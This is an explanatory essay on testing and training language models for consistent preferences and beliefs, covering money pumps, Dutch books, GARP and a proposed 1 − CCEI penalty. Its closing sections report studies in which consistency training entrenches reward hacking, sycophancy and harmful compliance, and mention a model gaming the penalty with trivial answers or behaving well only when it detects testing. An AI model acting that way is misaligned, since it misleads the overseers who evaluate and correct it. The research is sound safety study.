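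Andrews says that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) showed that money pumps can exploit language models' intransitive preferences, and that Dutch books can exploit their inconsistent probabilities. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a share price will rise and a 50% chance that it won't. A trader can sell the model one ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the price rises, and another for 50 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. The trader collects $1.10 and pays out exactly $1, so the model loses 10 cents either way. Chadwick and colleagues also discuss correcting such inconsistencies in a model's answers after it has given them.

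*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) asked models to forecast events based on stock returns and calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. The paper found substantial incoherence, which irrelevant details in the prompt could make about ten times worse.

Successful exploitation doesn't prove that a chooser has cyclic preferences. Suppose a candidate ranks full above associate and associate above assistant, but randomly makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. The dean can repeat the offer to swap full for assistant until the candidate accepts it by mistake, which takes ten tries on average. The other two swaps are improvements, so the candidate accepts each offer 90% of the time. A complete cycle takes about 12 offers instead of three, but it still costs the candidate $60.

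### Seven explanations for one annotator's cycle

Suppose one annotator's verdicts on the three headache replies from the earlier example form the same cycle as the majority's did. They pick the brief reply over the thorough one, the thorough one over the reassuring one, and the reassuring one over the brief one. At least seven things could have caused this without the annotator having cyclic preferences:

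| Cause | How it could produce the cycle | What an auditor would see |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | The annotator likes the brief reply best but misclicked on the last pair | When they judge each pair several times, their most frequent verdicts fit a ranking |
| Forced choice between equals | They like all three replies equally | They use an "equal" button, and a small improvement to one reply settles the choice |
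| Options they can't compare | They can't weigh reassurance against information | A small improvement to one reply doesn't settle the choice |
| Changed description | The question says "worried" in one pair and "in pain" in another | Their verdict changes when the auditor rewords the question |
| Dependence on the menu | The thorough reply seems careful next to the reassuring one but long-winded next to the brief one | Adding a third reply to the screen changes which of the first two they prefer |
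| Changed preferences | They came to value reassurance halfway through the job | Their earlier verdicts fit one ranking and their later ones another |
| Several choosers | Two people share the account | Each person's verdicts fit a ranking |

The auditor should start by repeating all three pairs, showing the replies in both orders to catch position bias. If the annotator makes independent errors on 20% of comparisons, one verdict per pair produces a cycle 16% of the time. Taking the majority of five verdicts on each pair reduces this to about 5%. If the cycle persists after many repeats, random error is a poor explanation.

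Repeating questions can't remove every inconsistency. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six language models a description of a person's preferences and asked how much that person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one option would have to change to make the person indifferent between two. If the person would pay $300 for one room and $250 for another, and both cost the same, raising the price of the first by $50 should make the person indifferent. The two kinds of question often gave different results, even after the researchers averaged repeated answers. They note that people's intransitive judgments, by contrast, mostly involve options of nearly equal value.

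### Ties and options that can't be compared

An annotator who likes two replies equally and one who can't compare them may each give different verdicts on different days. Gustafsson separates the two cases by making one option slightly better or worse. If an annotator likes both replies equally, fixing a typo in one should be enough to make them prefer it. If they can't decide whether reassurance matters more than information, fixing the typo probably won't settle their choice.

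*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a more serious example. Someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where they risk severe poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option and still not be indifferent, since an extra $100 with one of the options wouldn't settle the choice.

An "equal" button alone can't distinguish indifference from an inability to compare the options, because someone may press it in either case. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (2025) describes a method that lets a language model report indifference and separately records a failure to give any valid answer. An auditor could also add a "can't compare" option for people or models.

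### When the same option is not really the same

The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a guest who politely leaves the last apple in a bowl but would take an apple if there were two. These choices look inconsistent only if we describe both as "an apple or nothing", which ignores the difference between taking the last apple and taking one of two.

A menu can produce a cycle in this way. In an example Gustafsson discusses, someone prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. They enjoy staying home, but would feel like a coward if they stayed there to avoid the mountains. The cycle disappears if we treat "staying home" and "staying home as a coward" as different options.

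Redescribing the options can explain away too much, because we could excuse any cycle by describing them so finely that no two choices involve the same option. *a confusion about preference orderings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent that is happy to go around a cycle forever, even if it pays each time. If we describe its options as whole histories instead of momentary states, its preferences may have no cycle at all. Gustafsson would count two descriptions as different options only if it's rational to care about the difference. A practical rule for auditors is to decide which differences count before they look at the choices.

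Andrews recommends counting a contradiction against a language model even if it appears only when the experimenter rewords the question. This makes sense for testing whether someone can rely on the model. To find the cause, the experimenter also needs to test each wording separately, because the model might be consistent within each one.

Besides repeats and rewordings, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest varying the order of presentation to detect satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable answer to save effort.

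If none of the seven explanations fits, the annotator may really have cyclic preferences. For example, they may ignore small differences in accuracy but not large ones, much as the candidate ignored small differences in salary. The money pump argument applies most directly to these annotators.

### One model's cycle

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found a cycle in the choices of GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They used dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment, in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

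Chawla and colleagues tested seven models on these dilemmas, on jokes, and on two factual tasks. They asked about every pair repeatedly, using four wordings, both option orders and random option labels. They found more violations of strong stochastic transitivity than a single noisy ranking would produce in nearly every combination of model and task. The violations remained significant when they analyzed each wording and order separately, so changes in wording or order can't fully explain them.

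The researchers conclude that no single ranking with random noise fits the data, but their test assumes that every option is equally noisy. The model that Mazeika and colleagues used allows some options to be noisier than others, so it can also violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and only C's utility varies, with a standard deviation of 3. A always beats B, and B beats C 63% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires A to beat C every time, but A beats C only 75% of the time. The model still can't produce a cycle of majority choices like the one about the athlete, because the option with the higher average always wins more than half the time.

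A change in preferences is also unlikely, since the weights of a downloaded model stay the same between questions. Ties can't easily explain why the model strongly favored one answer in the last pair. But the model may have been unable to compare some of these people, since it had to choose someone every time even if it couldn't. The menu might also matter if the model gives more weight to occupation in a pair with the executive and to age in a pair with the old woman.

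Chawla and colleagues favor the explanation that violations arise from treating several choosers as one. They suggest that a model learns conflicting perspectives from its training data and that different perspectives may determine different answers. To test this, they fitted a mixture of up to five rankings and used it to predict choices on held-out pairs. In most cases it predicted at least as well as a single ranking, with some of the largest gains on the Moral Machine dilemmas. The mixture fitted to GPT-OSS 20B's answers to those dilemmas was equivalent to nearly four equally common rankings.

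But a mixture can predict well without consisting of moral perspectives. The method also found several rankings in some models' answers about which US city has more people. In DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers, Denver, the 19th largest city, came third in two of the rankings and 41st in the most common one. The researchers attribute this to confusion about particular cities. They also acknowledge that errors shared across several comparisons could look like separate rankings.

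A useful further test would be to ask the same questions with the model playing a single role throughout, such as a nurse, an engineer or a retired teacher, and to repeat this for several roles. If the cycle disappeared within each role, the model was probably mixing perspectives. That explanation would be less convincing if the cycle remained in every role. The roles shouldn't imply obvious views about whom to save, because a persona who always protects the elderly would remove the cycle by giving the model a ranking.

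### Is consistency the right standard?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI developers rely too heavily on preferences. A utility function requires that a person can compare every pair of options, but people may not always be able to, as when they must choose between poverty and political freedom. Preferences also leave out people's reasons. An annotator might pick a reassuring reply because they value kindness or because they distrust medical detail, and these reasons could lead to opposite choices on the next question.

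One proposed model divides a decision into three stages. A person first judges the options by separate values, such as honesty and kindness, then weighs those values against each other where possible, and then decides. The weighing can depend on the context and leave some options unranked. Two choices may therefore be inconsistent because the person weighed the same values differently in different contexts.

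They also object to using consistency as a standard of rationality. They argue that rational agents don't have to maximize expected utility, and that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. They would rather hold an AI system to standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have everyone with a stake negotiate those standards.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *there are no coherence theorems* points out that the theorems that derive a utility function from axioms don't show that an agent without one can be exploited. Showing that requires a money pump argument, which needs extra premises. Developers also don't always need consistent preferences for training. Nash learning from human feedback and the method in *Back to Blackwell* (2026) both work when preferences form cycles.

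Gustafsson argues that people who can't compare some options are also exploitable. Suppose someone has an apple and can't compare it with an orange. They might swap the apple for the orange, and then the orange for a bruised but otherwise identical apple, because they can't compare those either. They could refuse these swaps, but Gustafsson constructs a longer series of offers that leads such a person to pay for something they could have kept for free.

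This argument is less convincing than the one against cycles. A person who remembers giving up the good apple can refuse the bruised one without acting against their preferences, because they don't prefer the bruised apple to the orange. The candidate with cyclic preferences can't do the same, since refusing the dean's last offer means turning down a contract they prefer. Gustafsson would object that the good apple is gone and should no longer matter. But it's hard to see what is irrational about using memory to choose between two options when you prefer neither, and an AI agent could easily keep a record of what it has given up.

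The better reply to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is that people can't trust an agent if its choice in one situation doesn't help them predict its choice in a similar one. Ajayi and colleagues make this argument, though not in response to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. It applies even if developers replace preferences with standards for each role. An assistant isn't following a standard of confidentiality if it protects a patient's privacy when a question is worded one way but reveals the same information when it's worded another way.

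The two positions are compatible if we ask for a narrower kind of consistency. A good assistant should treat cases alike unless they differ in a relevant way, and improving an option shouldn't make the assistant less likely to choose it. The assistant doesn't need to rank every possible outcome. "I can't decide" may be the most accurate answer a model can give when asked to choose between political freedom and material security, but a forced-choice test would make it pick one and could then count the result as a violation.

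## What passing shows, and whether to train models to pass

If a chooser's purchases satisfy GARP, at least one well-behaved utility function fits all of them. Passing establishes nothing more, even for a language model that treats similar cases the same way.

### Two perfect scores

Suppose two models each have $120 a month to spend on planting or felling trees in a wood. The first spends three-quarters of the money on planting, and the second spends three-quarters on felling.

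| Prices of planting and felling a tree | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1: $3 and $2 | Plants 30, fells 15 | Plants 10, fells 45 |
| Month 2: $2 and $3 | Plants 45, fells 10 | Plants 15, fells 30 |

Both models respond sensibly to prices, and both would have a CCEI of 1 on any list of budgets, because spending fixed shares maximizes a well-behaved utility function. After two months, the wood has gained 50 trees under the first model and lost 50 under the second.

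Developers can create such pairs deliberately. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on choices calculated from different utility functions. One version learned from the best choices of a purely self-interested player, and another from those of a player with moral preferences. Each set of training choices maximizes its own utility function, so a developer can't use a consistency test to choose between the versions.

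### What a pass leaves open

Many utility functions usually fit the same purchases, and Andrews suggests examining the whole set once a model has passed. An auditor can learn from the set even if it is large. In month 1, the second model planted 10 trees and felled 45 when it could have planted 30 and felled 15 for the same $120, so every utility function that fits its choices must rank the first option at least as high as the second.

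The next choice may not fit any of these functions. But if a model passes 60 independently drawn batches of 25 budgets, an auditor can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than about 5% of further batches drawn in the same way. This result may not hold for other goods or other wordings. People who pass make only slightly more predictable choices than those who fail. Aguiar and Kashaev scored forecasts of 154 people's choices on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average was 0.723 for the 20 people who satisfied GARP and 0.688 for the rest.

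A pass also doesn't show that anything inside the chooser corresponds to the utility function. A spreadsheet that always assigns three-quarters of the budget to felling would score 1. Seror makes the same point about moral questions, noting that the test doesn't identify where the consistency comes from and that nearly consistent answers don't show that a model understands morality.

To find an internal counterpart, researchers have to look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), researchers did this with two open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. They fitted utilities to each model's choices between pairs of tasks, then looked for a direction in the activations that predicted those utilities. They tested the prediction on separate tasks, and also found that pushing the activations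 along this direction changed the model's choices. This is much better evidence of an internal counterpart than a consistency score. But the preferences depended on the persona the model adopted, so the direction doesn't necessarily represent one fixed utility function.

### Turning the test into a penalty

Because Afriat's theorem runs in both directions, a developer who eliminated every GARP violation from a set of answers would know that some utility function fits them, without having to choose the function. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews therefore proposes 1 − CCEI as a measure of inconsistency that needs no human labels. The February 2026 version presented it as a training penalty, and the August version also recommends it for evaluation. The procedure has five steps:

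1. Draw prices and a budget at random for each problem.
2. Give the model one role for the whole batch, such as a household shopper or someone saving for retirement.
3. Describe the problems in several different ways.
4. Collect the model's allocations and calculate 1 − CCEI for the batch, counting contradictions between wordings as well as within them.
5. Report the result as a score, or use it as a penalty in training.

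The developer then repeats the procedure with other roles and goods. A second model could also propose new problems, using earlier penalties to find those most likely to expose contradictions.

In the third step, if two wordings describe exactly the same budget, different answers that spend all the money are only tied, like (4, 6) and (6, 4) in the earlier example. They satisfy GARP, so the penalty is zero. Drawing new prices for each wording avoids this problem and also prevents the exact ties that can keep the CCEI from detecting a violation.

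Andrews describes the penalty as a special case of a broader idea from Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), who argue in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* that developers should train models on the relationships between their answers. The simplest version adds a term to the usual training objective:

ordinary reward − λ(1 − CCEI)

Here λ controls how much consistency matters. Since the model's answers are text, a developer would probably use reinforcement learning and treat the penalty as a negative reward.

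One weakness of this signal is that it usually depends on a single answer in the batch. The rice and beans shopper, for example, has a penalty of 0.2. Changing the first purchase from (2, 4) to (3, 3.5) would reduce the penalty to 0.05, but small changes to the second or third purchase would not change it.

Aguiar and Kashaev object that the penalty could interfere with training in unexpected ways, that someone has to choose λ, and that the CCEI is an unreliable measure. *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency* supports the last point. The correlation between people's CCEIs on two sets of choices was −0.03, compared with 0.30 for the Houtman–Maks index and 0.35 for the minimum cost index. Low reliability matters less for training a model than for ranking people, because the developer compares the model with itself and can easily average the penalty over hundreds of batches.

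### Penalties for beliefs and for choices under uncertainty

Andrews proposes a similar penalty for probabilities, based on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no one can make a Dutch book against it. The penalty is the largest profit per dollar staked that a trader could guarantee. In the earlier share price example, the model loses 10 cents on two $1 tickets, so its penalty is 0.05.

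*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a related method that fine-tunes a model on a loss that penalizes drift in its average estimate as it reads further answers sampled from itself. If the model gives a 60% chance of rain, its estimates after reading those answers should still average 60%.

A model could have coherent probabilities and satisfy GARP but still fail to combine beliefs and preferences properly. For example, a model might divide money between tickets that pay $1 if it rains and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry:

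| Budget | Prices of rain and dry tickets | Tickets bought |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $2 and $1 | 4 rain, 2 dry |
| $100 | $1 and $2 | 20 rain, 40 dry |

These choices satisfy GARP, because the second bundle would have cost $80 when the model had only $10. But if extra money has diminishing returns, buying more rain tickets at twice the price makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. The second choice makes sense only if dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain, so no single belief about the weather fits both choices.

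Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found the exact condition under which one set of beliefs and one utility function for money, with diminishing returns, fit a finite list of such choices. Andrews turns this condition into a penalty by ignoring comparisons between similar payoffs, much as the CCEI does with similar costs. The penalty here is 0.5 because the smaller payoff in each choice is half the larger one. Unlike 1 − CCEI, the penalty is zero only when the choices pass the exact test. Andrews found no published test of this kind on language models.

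A developer may not want to eliminate every violation of this condition. The condition rules out ambiguity aversion, a preference for known risks over unknown ones, which could be sensible in a medical assistant. Some weaker conditions allow it.

### The nearest experiments

Andrews doesn't train a language model with any of these penalties. The nearest experiment with GARP is *GARP-EFM*, in which Aguiar and Kashaev fine-tuned Chronos-2, Amazon's model for forecasting series of numbers. They created 50,000 artificial consumers, each making 50 purchases of three goods. A program drew each purchase at random and normally kept it only if the consumer's purchases still satisfied GARP.

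They then tested the model on the 154 people from the three-good investment experiment described earlier. Given each person's first 35 choices and the prices for the later ones, the model predicted what the person would buy. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and actual bundles, so lower is better.

| Choices predicted | Random bundles | Original Chronos-2 | Fine-tuned Chronos-2 | Reduction from fine-tuning |
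|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next 1 | 31.48 | 20.53 | 14.09 | 31% |
| Next 5 | 29.98 | 16.97 | 14.04 | 17% |
| Next 10 | 29.75 | 16.83 | 13.92 | 17% |
| Next 15 | 29.95 | 17.29 | 14.23 | 18% |

Fine-tuning improved the ten-choice forecasts for 121 people and worsened them for 33. The gains are large, especially given that most of these people violated GARP.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the artificial data's consistency with GARP. The data also showed the model that people have a fixed budget and that a given share of it buys less when prices rise. Data from random choosers who spend their whole budget would show the same things. Aguiar and Kashaev didn't compare their model with one fine-tuned on such data, which would have isolated the effect of consistency. The experiment shows that consistent data can improve forecasts of people's choices, but it doesn't show that training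 can make a model's own choices consistent.

In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to make consistent comparisons. They took human judgments of pairs of summaries and reversed 10% of the judgments to simulate mistakes. Then they ranked the summaries by wins and losses and generated new comparisons that all fit the ranking. The table shows how Llama 3 8B performed after training on different versions of the data.

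| Training data | Agreement with people | Groups of five summaries without a cycle | Same verdict in either order | Consistent verdict when the question is negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Judgments with mistakes | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Repaired comparisons | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Repaired and negated comparisons | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

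Training on the repaired data made the model more consistent with little loss of agreement with people. But most of the improvement in the middle two columns came from ordinary training on the flawed judgments. The repair method also needs human labels, which Andrews's penalty is meant to avoid.

### Learning a trivial rule

The easiest way for a model to eliminate the penalty may be to ignore the question. For example, a model that always splits the budget evenly has a penalty of zero. Reversing the price wording exposes some simple rules but not this one, because an even split buys the same things under both wordings.

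Pres and colleagues recommend training for consistency together with ordinary objectives such as helpfulness, or limiting how far the model can move from its original behavior. Either could work, but the penalty's weight, λ, matters. Suppose thoughtful allocations get 0.05 more ordinary reward than even splits, but have an average penalty of 0.1 before weighting, while even splits have none. If λ is more than 0.5, training will favor even splits. Ordinary objectives also do little to prevent this if they never reward good answers to budget questions.

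*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) deals with a similar problem. Its method searches for labels that a model can easily predict from one another, and giving every item the same label would meet that goal. To prevent this, the method adds simple logical constraints, such as the rule that two different answers to the same sum can't both be correct. The resulting labels worked as well as correct ones for training models on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

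A developer could add similar constraints to budget problems, such as requiring the model to buy less meat for the vegetarian household mentioned earlier. But someone would have to decide which facts should matter, so the method would then depend partly on human judgment.

### Passing only on familiar problems

A model might learn to be consistent on budget questions without becoming more consistent elsewhere. Pres and colleagues hope that consistency training will generalize, just as training on some instructions teaches models to follow others. The last column of the table from *Aligning with Logic* is evidence against this. Training on repaired comparisons did not help the model on negated questions, even though these were about the same kind of summaries. The model improved on negated questions only after it was trained on them directly.

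Consistency can also improve without a penalty. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model to forecast real events and found that its forecasts also contradicted each other less. Training on accuracy may therefore be better where the right answers eventually become known. Preferences have no such answers, so the best safeguard is to reserve some roles, goods and question formats for testing. If the penalty decreases on the training problems but not on the held-out ones, the model has learned to pass the test without becoming more consistent in general.

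### Pursuing a bad goal more consistently

The penalty is equally low for the model that plants trees and the one that fells them, but training may still favor one over the other. Suppose a model favors felling in 80% of its answers and planting in the other 20%, and any batch containing both is inconsistent. With three independent answers per batch, batches that consistently favor felling would be 64 times as common as those that consistently favor planting (0.8³ compared with 0.2³), so rewarding consistency would mostly reinforce felling.

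Africa and Mani (2026) studied this risk at the UK AI Security Institute in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They gave open-weight models one of four kinds of bad behavior, then applied seven methods that train a model to agree with itself. In one method, the model revises its own draft and is then fine-tuned on the revision.

| Bad behavior | Share of runs in which it became less common |
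|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment: broadly harmful behavior after narrow training, such as on risky financial advice | 72% |
| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 63% |
| Relying on misleading patterns in the data | 50% |
| Sycophancy: agreeing with users who are wrong | 25% |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses behavior that varies a lot and strengthens behavior that is already stable. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while the reward hacking took many forms. More worryingly, the average score on a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

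None of the seven methods used GARP, and the researchers had made the models misbehave on purpose, so a CCEI penalty might affect an ordinary model differently. The starting model seems to matter a great deal. Consistency training increased sycophancy by about 20 percentage points in the base Llama 3.1 models but had almost no average effect on the instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani recommend removing stable bad behavior before consistency training and repeating safety tests afterwards.

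Arguably, consistency also makes bad goals easier to find. A few budgets are enough to show that the second model in the example spends three-quarters of its money on felling, whereas the same tendency could go unnoticed for longer in an erratic model. Pres and colleagues add that a model trained to describe its own behavior accurately might simply report a bad goal. But a CCEI penalty doesn't train models to describe themselves, and Yamin and colleagues found that models often do this badly. Pres and colleagues also acknowledge that strong pressure to be consistent everywhere could lead a model to develop a stable picture of itself. This might help it recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then.

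For now, the case for using 1 − CCEI as a score is much stronger than the case for using it as a training penalty. Measuring a model doesn't change it, and nobody has yet shown that training with the penalty improves a language model's decisions. A first training experiment should use a small model that nobody relies on, and should compare both the model's choices and their consistency before and after training.
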